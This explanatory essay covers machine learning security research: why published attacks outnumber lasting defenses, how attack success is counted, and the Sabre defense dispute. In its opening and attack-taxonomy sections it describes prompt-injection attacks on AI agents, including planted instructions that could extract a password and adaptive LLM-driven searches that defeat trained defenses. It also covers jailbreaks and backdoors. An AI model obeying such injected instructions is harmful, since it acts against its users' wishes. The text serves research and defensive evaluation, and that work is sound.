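# Why published attacks on machine learning outnumber lasting defenses, and what this hides about deployed systems

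## Attacks, defenses and what it means to break one

Machine learning security is the study of how people can make a learned system misbehave or leak data, and of what can stop them. An attack is a method for causing such a failure, and a defense is a method meant to prevent, detect or limit attacks. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) reported that attack research had flourished while defenses had improved slowly, and that other researchers soon found errors or gaps in the testing behind most proposed defenses.

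A more recent case concerns AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as email or a web browser. Strangers can plant instructions in the pages and messages an agent reads. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained a model to ignore such instructions. They tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks with attacks planted in the material the agent reads. The attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time, compared with 14.7% for the same model without the extra training. Later that year, in *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked the same defense on 80 AgentDojo tasks and succeeded on 96% of them.

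AgentDojo's planted instructions come from a fixed list. Nasr and colleagues instead had a second language model write them. They showed this model how the defended agent had reacted, along with a score from 1 to 10 from a third model, and let it revise the instructions, eight candidates at a time. They left out AgentDojo's banking tasks, so the two percentages do not cover the same tasks, but this cannot explain much of the gap.

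For one defense after another, attack success rates that were near zero have later risen above 90%. We need to know what each test measured to explain this pattern, or to judge how much such a result implies about the products people use every day, but researchers often use the same words for different measurements.

### Classifiers, gradients and language models

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as a photograph to "cat" or "dog", or a file to "malicious" or "harmless". It computes a score for each category using many adjustable values called weights. Developers set the weights by training. They run labeled examples through the classifier, measure the error with a formula called the loss, and adjust each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. They get these directions from the gradient, which lists how fast the loss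 rises or falls when each weight changes slightly.

An attacker can run the same calculation on the image instead of the weights, and then change the pixels so that the loss goes up. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe the usual procedure, which in one common form repeats this step, perhaps a thousand times:

$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x} L(x_k, y))\big)$$

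Here $x_k$ is the image after $k$ steps, $y$ its correct label, $L$ the loss and $\alpha$ the step size. Proj keeps each pixel's change within the permitted limit. Some defenses only make the gradient unreliable, so this search fails even though misleading images still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking.

A language model predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. Chatbots are language models that developers have trained further to follow instructions and to refuse some requests. The developer's rules, the user's question and the contents of a web page all reach the model as one sequence of text, and the model has only markers and training to distinguish instructions from text it should only read. Text is also made of whole words or fragments, which can't be changed by 3% the way a pixel can be brightened, so gradients are less useful to an attacker than they are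 with images. Nasr and colleagues cite a well-known gradient method that takes 500 steps, with 512 queries at each, to tune an ending of only 20 word fragments. People who write attacks by hand routinely do better than gradient methods.

### The main kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that a model misreads it. For a classifier $f$ and an image $x$ with correct label $y$, the changed image $x'$ must satisfy $f(x') \neq y$ while staying close to the original. The most common definition of "close" is the max-norm limit:

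$$\|x' - x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon$$

No pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and $\epsilon$ is 8, a pixel at 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and every other pixel may also change by up to 8. A person would see the same picture. Carlini and colleagues concede that this limit matches real threats poorly, since few real attackers care about it. They defend it as precise enough to test, and argue that a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker too.

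Jailbreaks and prompt injections are both attacks on language models, but they differ in who attacks whom. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and writes a prompt that gets the model to break its developer's rules, for instance by explaining how to build a weapon. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in material the model reads, and these make the model act against the user's wishes. Chen and colleagues train on harmless versions of this attack. In one, a user asks for a recipe, the data field contains "Omelette" followed by a question about the origins of yoga, and a model that starts answering the question has followed the injection. In a real attack, the hidden instruction might ask for a password. The user may not notice, because the agent can still complete the original task. In one set of tests in *SecPO* (2026), a paper on a newer defense, the agent completed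 the user's task in 75 of the 140 successful attacks.

Two more kinds of attack concern the training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the official glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines data poisoning as an attack in which the adversary controls part of the data that a model learns from. Membership inference determines whether a particular record was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model only on the records of patients with one disease, someone who learns that a neighbor's record was used also learns the neighbor's diagnosis.

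### What attackers know, and how testers keep score

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources the attacker has. Without one, nobody can show that a defense has failed, because its authors can always reply that they never meant to stop that attacker. Chen and colleagues' threat model excludes jailbreaks. It assumes that the attacker knows the user's request and can write into untrusted material, but cannot change the messages that the system marks as trusted.

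Studies differ most in how much they assume the attacker knows. A white-box attacker sees the model's internals, including its weights, and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker sees only outputs, which may include numerical scores or be only the final text. Vassilev and colleagues add "gray-box" for the many cases in between. A defense that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands black-box ones, but the reverse does not hold.

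By the standard rule, which the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs stated in 1883, a defense must hold even when the attacker knows its design. The defender may still keep a small secret, such as an encryption key. In machine learning, Carlini and colleagues accept such a secret only if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system.

AI-Guardian, a defense for image classifiers published at a leading security conference in 2023, failed the latter condition. It covered part of every image with a secret pattern and shuffled the category labels. Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, recovered both the pattern and the shuffling. To find the covered area, he changed one pixel at a time. If the output stayed the same, the pattern covered that pixel. This takes 785 queries for the images he used, which were handwritten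 digits 28 pixels square.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defense it is meant to beat. A static test set is a fixed list of known attacks that testers reuse against each new defense. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) compares the two approaches on seven current web-browsing agents and 1,024 tasks. Fixed injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4% of the tasks. When the attacker could revise each injection over up to 64 attempts, the success rate rose to 31% for the most resistant agent and 95% for the least resistant.

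Testers mainly report robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack, or attack success rate, which is the share of attempts or target tasks on which an attack achieves its goal. Both depend on the attack as much as on the defense. If a tester fools a classifier on 40 of 100 images, its robust accuracy is at most 60%, because a better attack might fool it on more. A published robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound, and a published attack success rate on a given set of tasks is a lower bound.

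The attack success rate depends just as much on whether it is counted by attempt or by task. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of working, independently of the others. The success rate is 5% by attempt, but with 64 attempts at each task, it is $1 - 0.95^{64}$, or about 96%, by task. Nasr and colleagues use both units in one paper. They count tasks for their automated search and submissions in the tables for their contest with human attackers.

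### Four meanings of "broken"

Researchers say that a defense is broken when they mean any of four things, which call for different evidence.

In the narrowest sense, breaking a defense means showing that its authors' stated claim is false. The attacker has to stay within the threat model the authors chose. If they claimed robustness to one kind of small change, defeating the defense with another kind is useful but, as Carlini and colleagues insist, not a break. AI-Guardian was broken in this sense, because its authors claimed 98% robustness and Carlini's attack cut this to 8% under their own assumptions. Meta-SecAlign is harder to classify. The paper's first version had "a secure foundation LLM" in its title, which the 96% result contradicts. The current version has a different title and concedes that the model "remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks". The 1.9% figure is still correct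 for the static test set.

"Broken" can also mean that the defense adds nothing over the undefended model. A defense can be much weaker than claimed and still be worth having, but Tramèr and colleagues report that they could reduce the accuracy of most of the thirteen defenses they attacked to that of a baseline model. For Meta-SecAlign, the benefit depends on the attack. In Chen and colleagues' own tests, a gradient attack succeeded 98.1% of the time without the defense and 47.1% with it. The search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded on 96% of the tasks despite the defense, so the defense can have protected at most 4% of them.

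Attackers can beat some defenses, but at a cost. *SecPO* reports that its defense raised the mean cost of a successful attack from $5.92 to $34.90 and the mean number of queries from 109 to 227. These averages leave out failed attacks, which the attacker also pays for. Paying $35 for each success would ruin a spammer's business but would not deter someone emptying a company's bank account. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set cost aside and assume an attacker with ample computing power, because they want to know whether a defense works at all. They refuse to call a defense secure if a cluster of processors can overcome it in a day. That is a sound rule for judging a scientific claim, but a company choosing a defense will also care how much an attack would cost.

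Finally, people may mean that an attacker can harm a deployed product that contains the defense. Chen and colleagues list several cases of prompt injection against products, including a 2024 demonstration by the security firm PromptArmor that planted text could extract data from Slack's AI assistant. But breaking a defense in the laboratory does not show that an attacker could harm a product that uses it, because the product may also have permission checks and human approval around the model. The attacker also needs a motive, and Carlini and colleagues note in their 2019 guide that the much-studied attack on how self-driving cars read road signs offers little financial reward. Success also depends on the attacker's goal. In *BrowseSafe++*, adapted attacks on the most resistant agent, Anthropic's Sonnet 5, succeeded 41% of the time when they only had to corrupt its answer and 8% when they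 had to change something in an application. Nasr and colleagues bypassed every filter they tried but still recommend filters for stopping unsophisticated attackers.

A defense can also work as promised while the product around it remains exposed, because attackers can use a route that the threat model left out. For example, Meta-SecAlign covers text, but Chen and colleagues report that injections hidden in images have succeeded against one of their defended models.

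### What counts as a lasting defense

A lasting defense is a published defense whose central claim still holds after adaptive attacks by people other than its authors. A defense that claims less can meet this definition more easily, so how much it claims needs checking as well as whether the claim held.

A defense does not count as lasting just because it is old. Suppose that nine defenses in ten are flawed, and that capable outsiders test one in fifty and always find the flaw if there is one. Out of a thousand defenses, they break 18. Of the 982 that remain, 882 are flawed, which is about 90%, almost the same share as at the start.

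The real share of defenses that get tested may be about that small. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) searched ten years of papers and found 1,652 that appeared to propose defenses against adversarial examples, though their filter let in some that did not. They estimated that later analysis had shown just over thirty peer-reviewed defenses to be ineffective. They picked out 211 papers with public code and clearly distinct methods, but after a few hours' work on each, they got the code for only 46 running. The rest failed mostly because the code relied on outdated software. An outsider who wanted to test those defenses would have had to rebuild them first.

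Defenses are getting easier to test. In the final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, a group of AI agents broke 37% of the real-world defenses in the collection, although some of those implementations were simplified, so breaking one does not prove that the original is broken. In *Claudini*, agents devised new attack algorithms. With white-box access, the best of these had a 100% success rate against Meta-SecAlign, compared with 82% for earlier automated methods.

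Even when an attack on a defense fails, the attack may have been too weak to show that the defense works. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an adaptive attack on Progent, a defense that restricts an agent's actions using rules outside the model. The adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack. The paper cautions that the low number may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defense.

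*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) introduced a partial check, for image classifiers, on whether an attack is strong enough to test a defense. The tester uses the defended classifier to build a two-category problem in which adversarial examples are certain to exist, then runs the same attack on it. If the attack finds none, its failure against the original defense is not evidence of security.

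## How many attack and defense papers there are

Attack papers outnumber defense papers, but probably by less than two to one across machine learning security as a whole. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) counted the attack and defense papers cited in 16 systematization papers, which are surveys that organize and assess a research area. After removing duplicates, Zhang had 644 attack papers and 518 defense papers, or 1.24 attack papers for every defense paper.

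Zhang counted a paper as an attack if its main contribution was to find, demonstrate, improve or evaluate a way of exploiting a weakness. A paper counted as a defense if it mainly offered a way to prevent, detect or limit such attacks, or proved that they could not succeed. Surveys, benchmarks and papers with no dominant contribution went into a third category, which the ratio excludes. Zhang labeled each paper from its title and the survey's description of it, and read the abstract only if these left doubt. Zhang reports no check on whether two people would assign the same labels.

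### Why the ratio is uncertain

These are papers that survey writers chose to cite, so the ratio of attacks to defenses depends heavily on which surveys are in the sample. Leaving out either of two surveys changes it a lot. One, on black-box attacks, cites 172 attacks and 5 defenses, and the other, on mathematical proofs of robustness, cites 19 attacks and 162 defenses. These counts come from Zhang's appendix, which lists them for each survey before duplicates were removed.

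| Surveys included | Attacks | Defenses | Attacks per defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 787 | 563 | 1.40 |
| Without the survey of black-box attacks | 615 | 558 | 1.10 |
| Without the survey of robustness proofs | 768 | 401 | 1.92 |
| Without either | 596 | 396 | 1.51 |

Attacks outnumber defenses in every row. They also outnumber defenses in most of the individual surveys (11 of the 16 according to Zhang's text, but 12 according to the table in the appendix). The median survey cites about 1.8 attacks per defense. Zhang points out that the surveys most skewed towards attacks each cover a particular class of attack, while those with more defenses than attacks mostly cover a particular kind of defense. A survey's ratio therefore depends largely on its subject, and the total depends partly on how many surveys of each kind happened to be in the sample.

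Removing duplicates cut the attack list by 143 entries (18%) and the defense list by 45 (8%), which lowered the ratio of attacks to defenses from 1.40 to 1.24. Survey writers apparently cite the same well-known attacks more often than the same defenses.

Some of the labels are also debatable. One survey covers tools that people use to stop facial-recognition systems from identifying them. Zhang counts these tools as attacks because they make a machine learning system fail, so the survey contributes 48 attacks and 13 defenses. Someone who cares mainly about the person in the photograph might swap the two labels. Swapping them for this survey alone would lower the ratio of attacks to defenses across all 16 surveys from 1.40 to 1.26.

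Zhang also counted papers in a second group of surveys, 21 according to the text and 24 according to the table, and reports a mean ratio of 2.15 attacks per defense. The mean covers only 15 of them, mostly because the others lack a count of either attacks or defenses. Averaging the ratios exaggerates the imbalance. If one survey cites three attacks per defense and another of the same size cites three defenses per attack, they cite equal numbers of each overall, but their ratios average 1.67. The 15 surveys together count 627 attacks and 374 defenses, a ratio of 1.68. Zhang's mean also omits a survey on machine unlearning, the removal of particular training data's influence from a model, although the table has both of its counts (14 attacks and 68 defenses). Including it lowers the combined ratio to 1.45.

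In the main sample, attack and defense papers appeared in similar numbers each year until about 2015. Attack papers began to outnumber defense papers around 2016, and the gap was largest in 2021. It narrowed after 2022, but Zhang warns against reading much into this, because surveys take years to include recent work.

### Security conferences and machine learning conferences

The ratio of attack papers to defense papers varies widely between venues. In Zhang's main sample, security venues account for 189 attack papers and 90 defense papers, or 2.10 to 1. All four leading security conferences have more attacks than defenses, and their ratios range from 1.95 at ACM CCS to 3.50 at USENIX Security. AI venues, which supplied more than half of the sample, account for 332 attack papers and 297 defense papers, or 1.12 to 1. The largest machine learning conferences have slightly more defenses than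 attacks, with ratios of 0.82 at NeurIPS, 0.84 at ICML and 0.95 at ICLR. Computer vision conferences raise the overall AI ratio, with 4.64 at CVPR and 10 or more at ICCV and ECCV.

The common complaint that researchers publish attacks and neglect defenses fits security and vision conferences. It doesn't fit the main machine learning conferences, although I would not put much weight on the exact figures for those.

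 The survey of robustness proofs alone supplied 162 of the defense entries, and researchers tend to publish such proofs at machine learning conferences.

Counting papers across whole conference proceedings avoids relying on survey writers' choices about which papers to include. The four leading security conferences published 1,549 papers in their main programs from 2019 to 2021. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) picked out 131 of these as candidates and dropped those outside their scope, such as work on federated learning, in which many devices train one model without pooling their data. Of the remaining 88 papers, 72% focused on attacks and 24 papers considered defenses, a ratio of about 2.7 to 1.

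Their rule for doubtful cases raised the attack share a little. They counted a paper as an attack paper if it proposed a new detector, such as one for network intrusions, and also tried some attacks on it. The appendix gives the attack share as 75%, not 72%. Neither point changes the result much, and it falls within the range that Zhang found for the same four conferences. Most of the attack papers also discuss some countermeasures, so they may still contain advice for defenders.

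### Counts for newer systems

Other researchers' counts of papers on large models and AI agents vary widely. *Safety at Scale* (2025) surveyed 390 technical papers on large models and found that 60% concerned attacks and 40% defenses.

For agents built on language models, the imbalance looks much larger. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) covers 116 papers, with 64 on attacks and 18 on defenses, a ratio of about 3.6 to 1. The rest concern governance, benchmarks and other matters. In *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026) screened 743 records, kept 85 papers and found a ratio of 3.9 to 1. One reviewer coded most of the papers. A second reviewer independently coded 15 of them and agreed on the category, such as attack or defense, 98% of the time. But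 the review gives inconsistent counts of papers on attacks against an agent's actions, with four in the text and nine in a table.

The result is different for robots and other physical agents controlled by large models, where reasonable choices about which records to include can put either attacks or defenses ahead. In *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected 58 attack records and 61 defense records up to August 2026 and marked how closely each fits the topic. Their core group, which directly concerns large models controlling physical agents, contains 50 attacks and 36 defenses, a ratio of 1.39 to 1. The other defenses mostly come from neighboring areas such as autonomous driving.

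Counting distinct attacks instead of papers is also difficult, because one attack can have many names. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues used a language model to extract 6,366 mentions of attacks from 932 papers on language model security. Merging different names for the same attack left 2,521 attacks. One well-known method, GCG, which uses gradients to find text that jailbreaks a model, appeared under 29 names. Their source was a database devoted to attacks and vulnerabilities, so it can't be used to count defenses.

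### From published defenses to ones that run

The search behind *AutoAdvExBench* gives a better idea of how many defenses exist. Carlini and colleagues started with nearly all the 612,495 papers posted to a large preprint server over ten years. A simple statistical filter reduced these to just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples, and a language model then picked out 1,652 possible defenses. Even allowing for false positives, this suggests that far more defenses exist against this one kind of attack than the 518 defenses of all kinds in Zhang's main sample.

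Part of the drop to 211 papers comes from leaving out near-duplicates. For example, adversarial training, which means training a classifier on adversarial examples, has dozens of variants, and an attack that beats one would probably beat the others. The code ran for 46 of the 211 papers (22%), though Carlini and colleagues stress that failing to run a paper's code does not show that the paper is wrong.

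Among the papers that Apruzzese and colleagues examined, the share with public code rose from about 25% in 2019 to 65% in 2021. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) analyzed 183 defenses against backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that an attacker plants during training and later activates with a trigger. About 80% of the papers on these defenses provide code. The nine conferences they searched published one such defense in 2018 and 51 in 2023, so researchers have not neglected the subject.

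The testing is weaker, since more than 73% of the backdoor defenses were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of very small images, and researchers almost never tried adaptive attacks on their own defenses. There are therefore many defenses, but few that outsiders can run and have seriously tried to break without success.

The ratio of attack papers to defense papers doesn't show how many defenses last, partly because one attack paper can break many defenses. Carlini and colleagues note that researchers don't usually consider breaking a single defense worth publishing, so attack papers tend to break several. The examples they cite break eight, nine, ten and thirteen. If thirteen teams each published a defense and one later paper broke them all, defense papers would outnumber attack papers thirteen to one, even though none of the defenses had lasted.

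### Whether the imbalance is a problem

Zhang argues that the imbalance between attacks and defenses is consistent enough to suggest that the field rewards attacks too much, but does not claim that the two should be equal in number. One objection is that a young field needs more attacks than defenses. Researchers have to learn how systems fail before they can protect them, and a defense designed too early may address the wrong threat. Attack research can also show that a danger is smaller than people thought. Zhang cites a survey of attacks that reconstruct private training data from the updates devices share in federated learning. The survey found some of these threats weaker than earlier papers had suggested.

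Zhang replies that researchers have studied adversarial examples, membership inference and model theft for years, so another attack in these areas may be worth less than a better defense. This seems right. Zhang also replies that the gap between attack and defense papers widened as the field grew, when it should have narrowed. But the gap can widen without attacks becoming more dominant. If a field publishes 12 attack papers and 10 defense papers in one year, and 120 and 100 in a later year, the gap grows from 2 to 20 while the ratio stays the same.

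The newer topics don't fit the objection well either. Language model agents and robots controlled by large models are both young research topics, yet the first has nearly four attacks per defense and the second has nearly equal numbers. In the full collection of Liu and colleagues, defenses outnumbered attacks in each year from 2023 to 2025, and attacks moved ahead only in 2026, by 30 to 23. A field that began by mapping threats and then turned to defenses would show the opposite order. This is only weak evidence, because the numbers are small and many of the defenses come from neighboring areas, but a field's age alone doesn't determine its ratio of attacks to defenses.

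The other objection is that researchers have proposed enough defenses, but they are hard to put to use. Some attackers can copy a model by measuring the power its chip draws or the signals it gives off, and stopping them may require new hardware, which researchers cannot supply by publishing a paper. Other defenses work only after careful tuning for each product, and companies may have good defenses that they never publish. Zhang accepts much of this and extends the proposal to cover engineering, maintenance and better ways for companies to share what they learn. But Zhang argues that other people cannot examine or build on defenses that companies keep private.

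The results from *AutoAdvExBench* give this second objection some support. If experienced researchers could not run most of the published code after a few hours' work on each defense, a company's engineers would probably struggle too. Many companies may not be trying. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which 41% of mobile apps that used machine learning had no protection for their models. Another untested defense would change little. A maintained version of an existing defense, published with the results of serious attempts to break it, would help both engineers who might adopt it and researchers who want to test it further.

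## Why attacks are easier to prove and publish than defenses

An attack paper has to show that at least one permitted input makes a system fail. A defense paper has to show that none does. For a classifier $f$, an image $x$ with label $y$ and a pixel limit $\epsilon$, the two claims are:

$$\text{Attack: for some } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \quad f(x') \neq y$$

$$\text{Defense: for every } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \quad f(x') = y$$

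One misclassified image proves that an attack works, and anyone can check it by running the classifier. A tester who tries a million images without finding a failure has not proved that a defense works, because the next image might fail. A 28-by-28 image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels. If an attacker can change each pixel by up to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, every pixel has at least nine permitted values, so a single original has at least $9^{784}$ permitted versions, a number with 749 digits.

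### Why testing cannot settle a defense claim

Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) argue in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* that defense is hard because a defended model has to give good outputs for every possible input, while models normally work well only on the small share of inputs they are likely to receive. Researchers can't test every input, so they would usually look for a proof that the defense rules out all adversarial examples. This is also hard to prove, because finding an adversarial example is a kind of optimization problem that mathematicians have few tools for describing.

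Their thought experiment about gradient masking shows how a failed search for adversarial examples can be mistaken for security. Suppose a classifier outputs "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat" for a photograph. An attacker can make small changes to the pixels and watch the cat score rise. If the developer hides the scores and shows only "airplane", small changes no longer affect the output. The attack fails, and a tester who tries only that attack will judge the defense highly effective. But the classifier still misclassifies every image it misclassified before. The attacker can train a copy of the classifier from its answers, find adversarial examples for the copy, and use them on the original, where they often work.

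The problem is older than machine learning. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that people can observe that a system is insecure but never that it is secure, because it may still fail later. He had used a six-letter lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without trouble. That record doesn't prove that the password is safe or refute someone who insists that an attacker will guess it one day.

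Herley's argument also limits what attack papers can establish. One successful attack refutes the claim that a defense is sufficient, but no observation can refute the claim that a defense is necessary unless the person making it says when and under what conditions the harm should appear. An attack paper may therefore demonstrate its attack beyond dispute, while its usual conclusion, that developers must now guard against that attack, remains untestable. Herley warns that recommended precautions accumulate as a result, because new attacks can add to the list but nothing can remove an item from it.

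Watching systems in use seldom shows whether a defense works, either. Herley notes that if an attack hits one user in a million each year, a researcher would probably have to follow millions of users for several years to see whether a precaution helped.

### Where this argument stops

A defense claim can be checked completely if it is narrow enough. Suppose the attacker may change only one pixel of the 28-by-28 digit, to any other brightness. There are $784 \times 255 = 199{,}920$ possible results, and a tester can run them all. Few real attackers would limit themselves to one pixel.

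A proof can cover more inputs than anyone could test. Goodfellow and Papernot point to differential privacy, a way of training that provably limits what a model can reveal about any one person's data, whatever the attacker knows. Certified defenses offer proofs for small changes to images. In cryptography, too, the defender seems to have the advantage, provided some reasonable assumptions hold. But Herley argues that every such proof starts from assumptions about what attackers cannot do. Critics know which assumptions to test, and a successful attack can still refute the security claim by showing that one of them was wrong.

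The claim also has to be definite. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recall Carlini's complaint that InstaHide's designers described it as private without defining privacy. Without a definition, nobody could show that an attack had broken it. A defense like this can stay "unbroken" indefinitely, but that isn't evidence that it works.

*Guarantees in Security* (2024) argues that a long line of refuted defenses is not troubling, because security claims have to improve through counterexamples, as scientific theories do in Karl Popper's account. That works if designers learn from each counterexample. But when Carlini and three colleagues attacked thirteen newer image defenses in 2020, they found that these failed in the same ways as defenses from two years earlier.

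### What authors and reviewers have to gain

This logic explains why defenses are hard to prove, but not why researchers publish so many that turn out not to work. Reviewers who applied it would accept few defenses, mostly with cautious claims. Yet the largest machine learning conferences publish roughly as many defenses as attacks. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, blames much of the problem on incentives.

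A researcher who has spent six months building a defense gains little by attacking it seriously. If the attack succeeds, the result is negative, and conferences rarely accept negative results. If it fails, the researcher has spent weeks on evidence that nobody required. Carlini doesn't accuse researchers of cheating. Ten of the thirteen papers that he and his colleagues studied did include an attack adapted to the defense, but the attacks were too weak. Good attacks take time and a habit of suspicion that researchers trained in machine learning often haven't had to develop.

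Reviewers could catch the weak tests, but too few know how. Carlini reports that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine learning conferences, had each recently received between 50 and 100 defenses. With that many, some papers will reach only reviewers who have never tested a defense, and will be accepted by luck. The pressure has since grown, with NeurIPS receiving more than 27,000 submissions on all subjects in 2025, about ten times as many as it received less than a decade earlier, according to Schaeffer and colleagues.

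Carlini's biggest worry is that conferences reject defenses that make modest claims. As far as he could tell, a defense had to promise high accuracy under every threat model to get accepted, and nearly every paper that promises this is wrong. He knew of good papers with much more restricted threat models that kept getting rejected. If he is right, reviewers have been rejecting the claims that testers have the best chance of checking.

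This is one researcher's account, and he gives no count of the rejected papers, but he has broken more than thirty published defenses and is unusually well placed to judge. Zhang describes similar pressures. Every newly released model gives attackers a new target and a possible new paper, and an attack can succeed by working against one version of one model under favorable conditions. People expect a defense to work across many models and data sets without making the system slower or less accurate. A defense may also interfere with other defenses, for instance by making a model more robust but less private.

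Attack papers can have trouble at review too. Carlini (2022), in *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"*, recalls that a European security conference rejected the original paper, which explained how to attack classifiers with gradients, for having "no real insights". Five years after publication, it was the sixth most cited paper ever to appear at a computer security conference. But the rejection dates from 2016, when few security researchers knew much about machine learning, and at least one reviewer thought the paper didn't belong at a security conference.

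An attack on a single published defense is harder to publish because, as Carlini and colleagues noted, it seldom counts as a contribution. Part of the reason is that such attacks are too easy. In his paper on AI-Guardian, Carlini estimates that breaking a published defense typically takes a few hours and no new technical ideas, and reviewers look for new ideas. An author who has broken only one defense therefore needs something else to contribute. Carlini, for example, presented the AI-Guardian attack as a study of whether GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, could write the attack code. Without such an addition, researchers have little reason to re-test a single defense, and most defenses are not re-tested.

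In 2024 Carlini offered to buy dinner for anyone who broke an adversarial example defense published at one of the four leading security conferences before he posted his own attack. He thought hundreds of people, if not thousands, had the skill, and he couldn't understand why dozens of them weren't racing to do it.

### The Sabre case

That offer was prompted by Sabre, a defense by Alec Diallo and Paul Patras that the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P) had accepted for 2024. Sabre filters noise out of an input and passes the result to a classifier. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color photographs, Diallo and Patras reported that the best attacks succeeded 11% of the time against Sabre, compared with 29% against the best earlier defense.

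Other numbers in the paper could not be right. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, works through the clearest one. A graph showed more than 60% accuracy on the handwritten digits of MNIST against an attacker who may change every pixel by up to 0.5. Brightness here runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. A black pixel is exactly 0.5 away from mid-grey, a white pixel is too, and every other pixel is closer:

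$$|x_i - 0.5| \le 0.5 \quad \text{whenever} \quad 0 \le x_i \le 1$$

The attacker may therefore turn every image into the same blank grey square, so that the classifier gets identical input each time. If it always answers "7", it is right only for the images that used to show a 7, about one in ten, and random guessing does no better. So no classifier can exceed about 10% accuracy at this limit, however it was built or trained. A result of 60% means the attacks used to test it missed a solution that takes no computing. Carlini and his coauthors had given this example in their 2019 guide to testing.

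The paper also reported that, on a set of spoken commands, Sabre's accuracy rose from about 84% with no attack to between 91% and 96% under several attacks. An attacker can always leave the input unchanged, so an attack that raises accuracy is worse for the attacker than no attack.

#### One line of code, then three repairs

Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, traced the results to Sabre's test code. When part of a defense has no usable gradient, attackers often pretend that this part leaves the image unchanged and use the gradient of the rest. Sabre's filter had a usable gradient, but the test code replaced it with this cruder estimate. Carlini changed one line to restore the real gradient. Accuracy under attack on MNIST fell below 5%, and then to 0% when he ran the attack for 100 steps instead of 7. It also fell to 0% on CIFAR-10.

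Diallo and Patras acknowledged the result and released new code, which rounded the pixel values before filtering them. Their paper had not mentioned rounding, but they told Carlini that it had always been part of the defense and that they had left it out as an unimportant detail. That is hard to accept, because the defense had just failed completely without it. Rounding has no useful gradient, so they had written a smooth substitute, but a bug made its gradient point away from the adversarial examples. Carlini restored the cruder gradient estimate he had removed earlier. The attack then succeeded on 21% of MNIST images, whereas a 2017 paper had reported 13% for rounding alone, so Sabre appeared to make rounding less effective. On CIFAR-10 the attack succeeded every time, though on a model that Carlini had trained himself with the Sabre code.

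The authors replied that CIFAR-10 needed a further change. Carlini emailed them six times in six weeks to ask what it was, then contacted the conference's program chairs. He published on May 6 without an answer. New code arrived at the end of the month, with about 300 lines of changes. It rounded the pixels to eight levels at a later stage, which made the gradient zero everywhere. Carlini turned off the rounding while computing the attack, turned it back on for the final test, and got 0% again.

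On June 4 the authors released a version without rounding, which they said matched their original experiments, although they had repeatedly called the rounding necessary. When Carlini ran their own attack on this version, accuracy rose to 100%, where the paper had reported 93%. He reasoned that if stepping in one direction helped the classifier, stepping in the other might hurt it, so he made the step size negative, and accuracy dropped to 4%. He sent the authors the images that had fooled their model, but they would not check them.

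#### What the authors said

Carlini showed Diallo and Patras an early copy of his criticisms of their tests and printed their replies in full. They agreed that the grey-image argument was "theoretically sound" but said this did not guarantee that any attack method would find such a change. They attributed the higher accuracy under attack to noise in the original data, which Sabre also filters out. Carlini replied that, if so, doing nothing would have been a stronger attack than the ones they used.

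They had taken "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the best of several existing attacks for each input, and they considered attacks designed specifically against Sabre outside the scope of the paper. They also excluded attacks that do not use gradients. Carlini replied that anyone who can compute a gradient can ignore it.

These replies are consistent if they mean only that Sabre resists the five types of attack it was tested against. A finite test can support that claim, but the claim is of little use for security because a real attacker can read the paper and try something else. The paper also led readers to expect more, describing Sabre as "virtually as robust against adaptive attacks as it is against weak attacks".

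Diallo and Patras also objected to Carlini's use of GPT-4, saying that language models make factual mistakes and should not judge research. Carlini had given GPT-4 his 2019 checklist and screenshots of their paper, asked for one thing that suggested a flawed evaluation, and received both of the impossible results described above. He had checked these two answers himself, so the objection doesn't make the paper's numbers credible. But he had worded his question as if something was wrong, and the exercise doesn't show how often GPT-4 would have reported flaws in a sound paper.

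#### The year before

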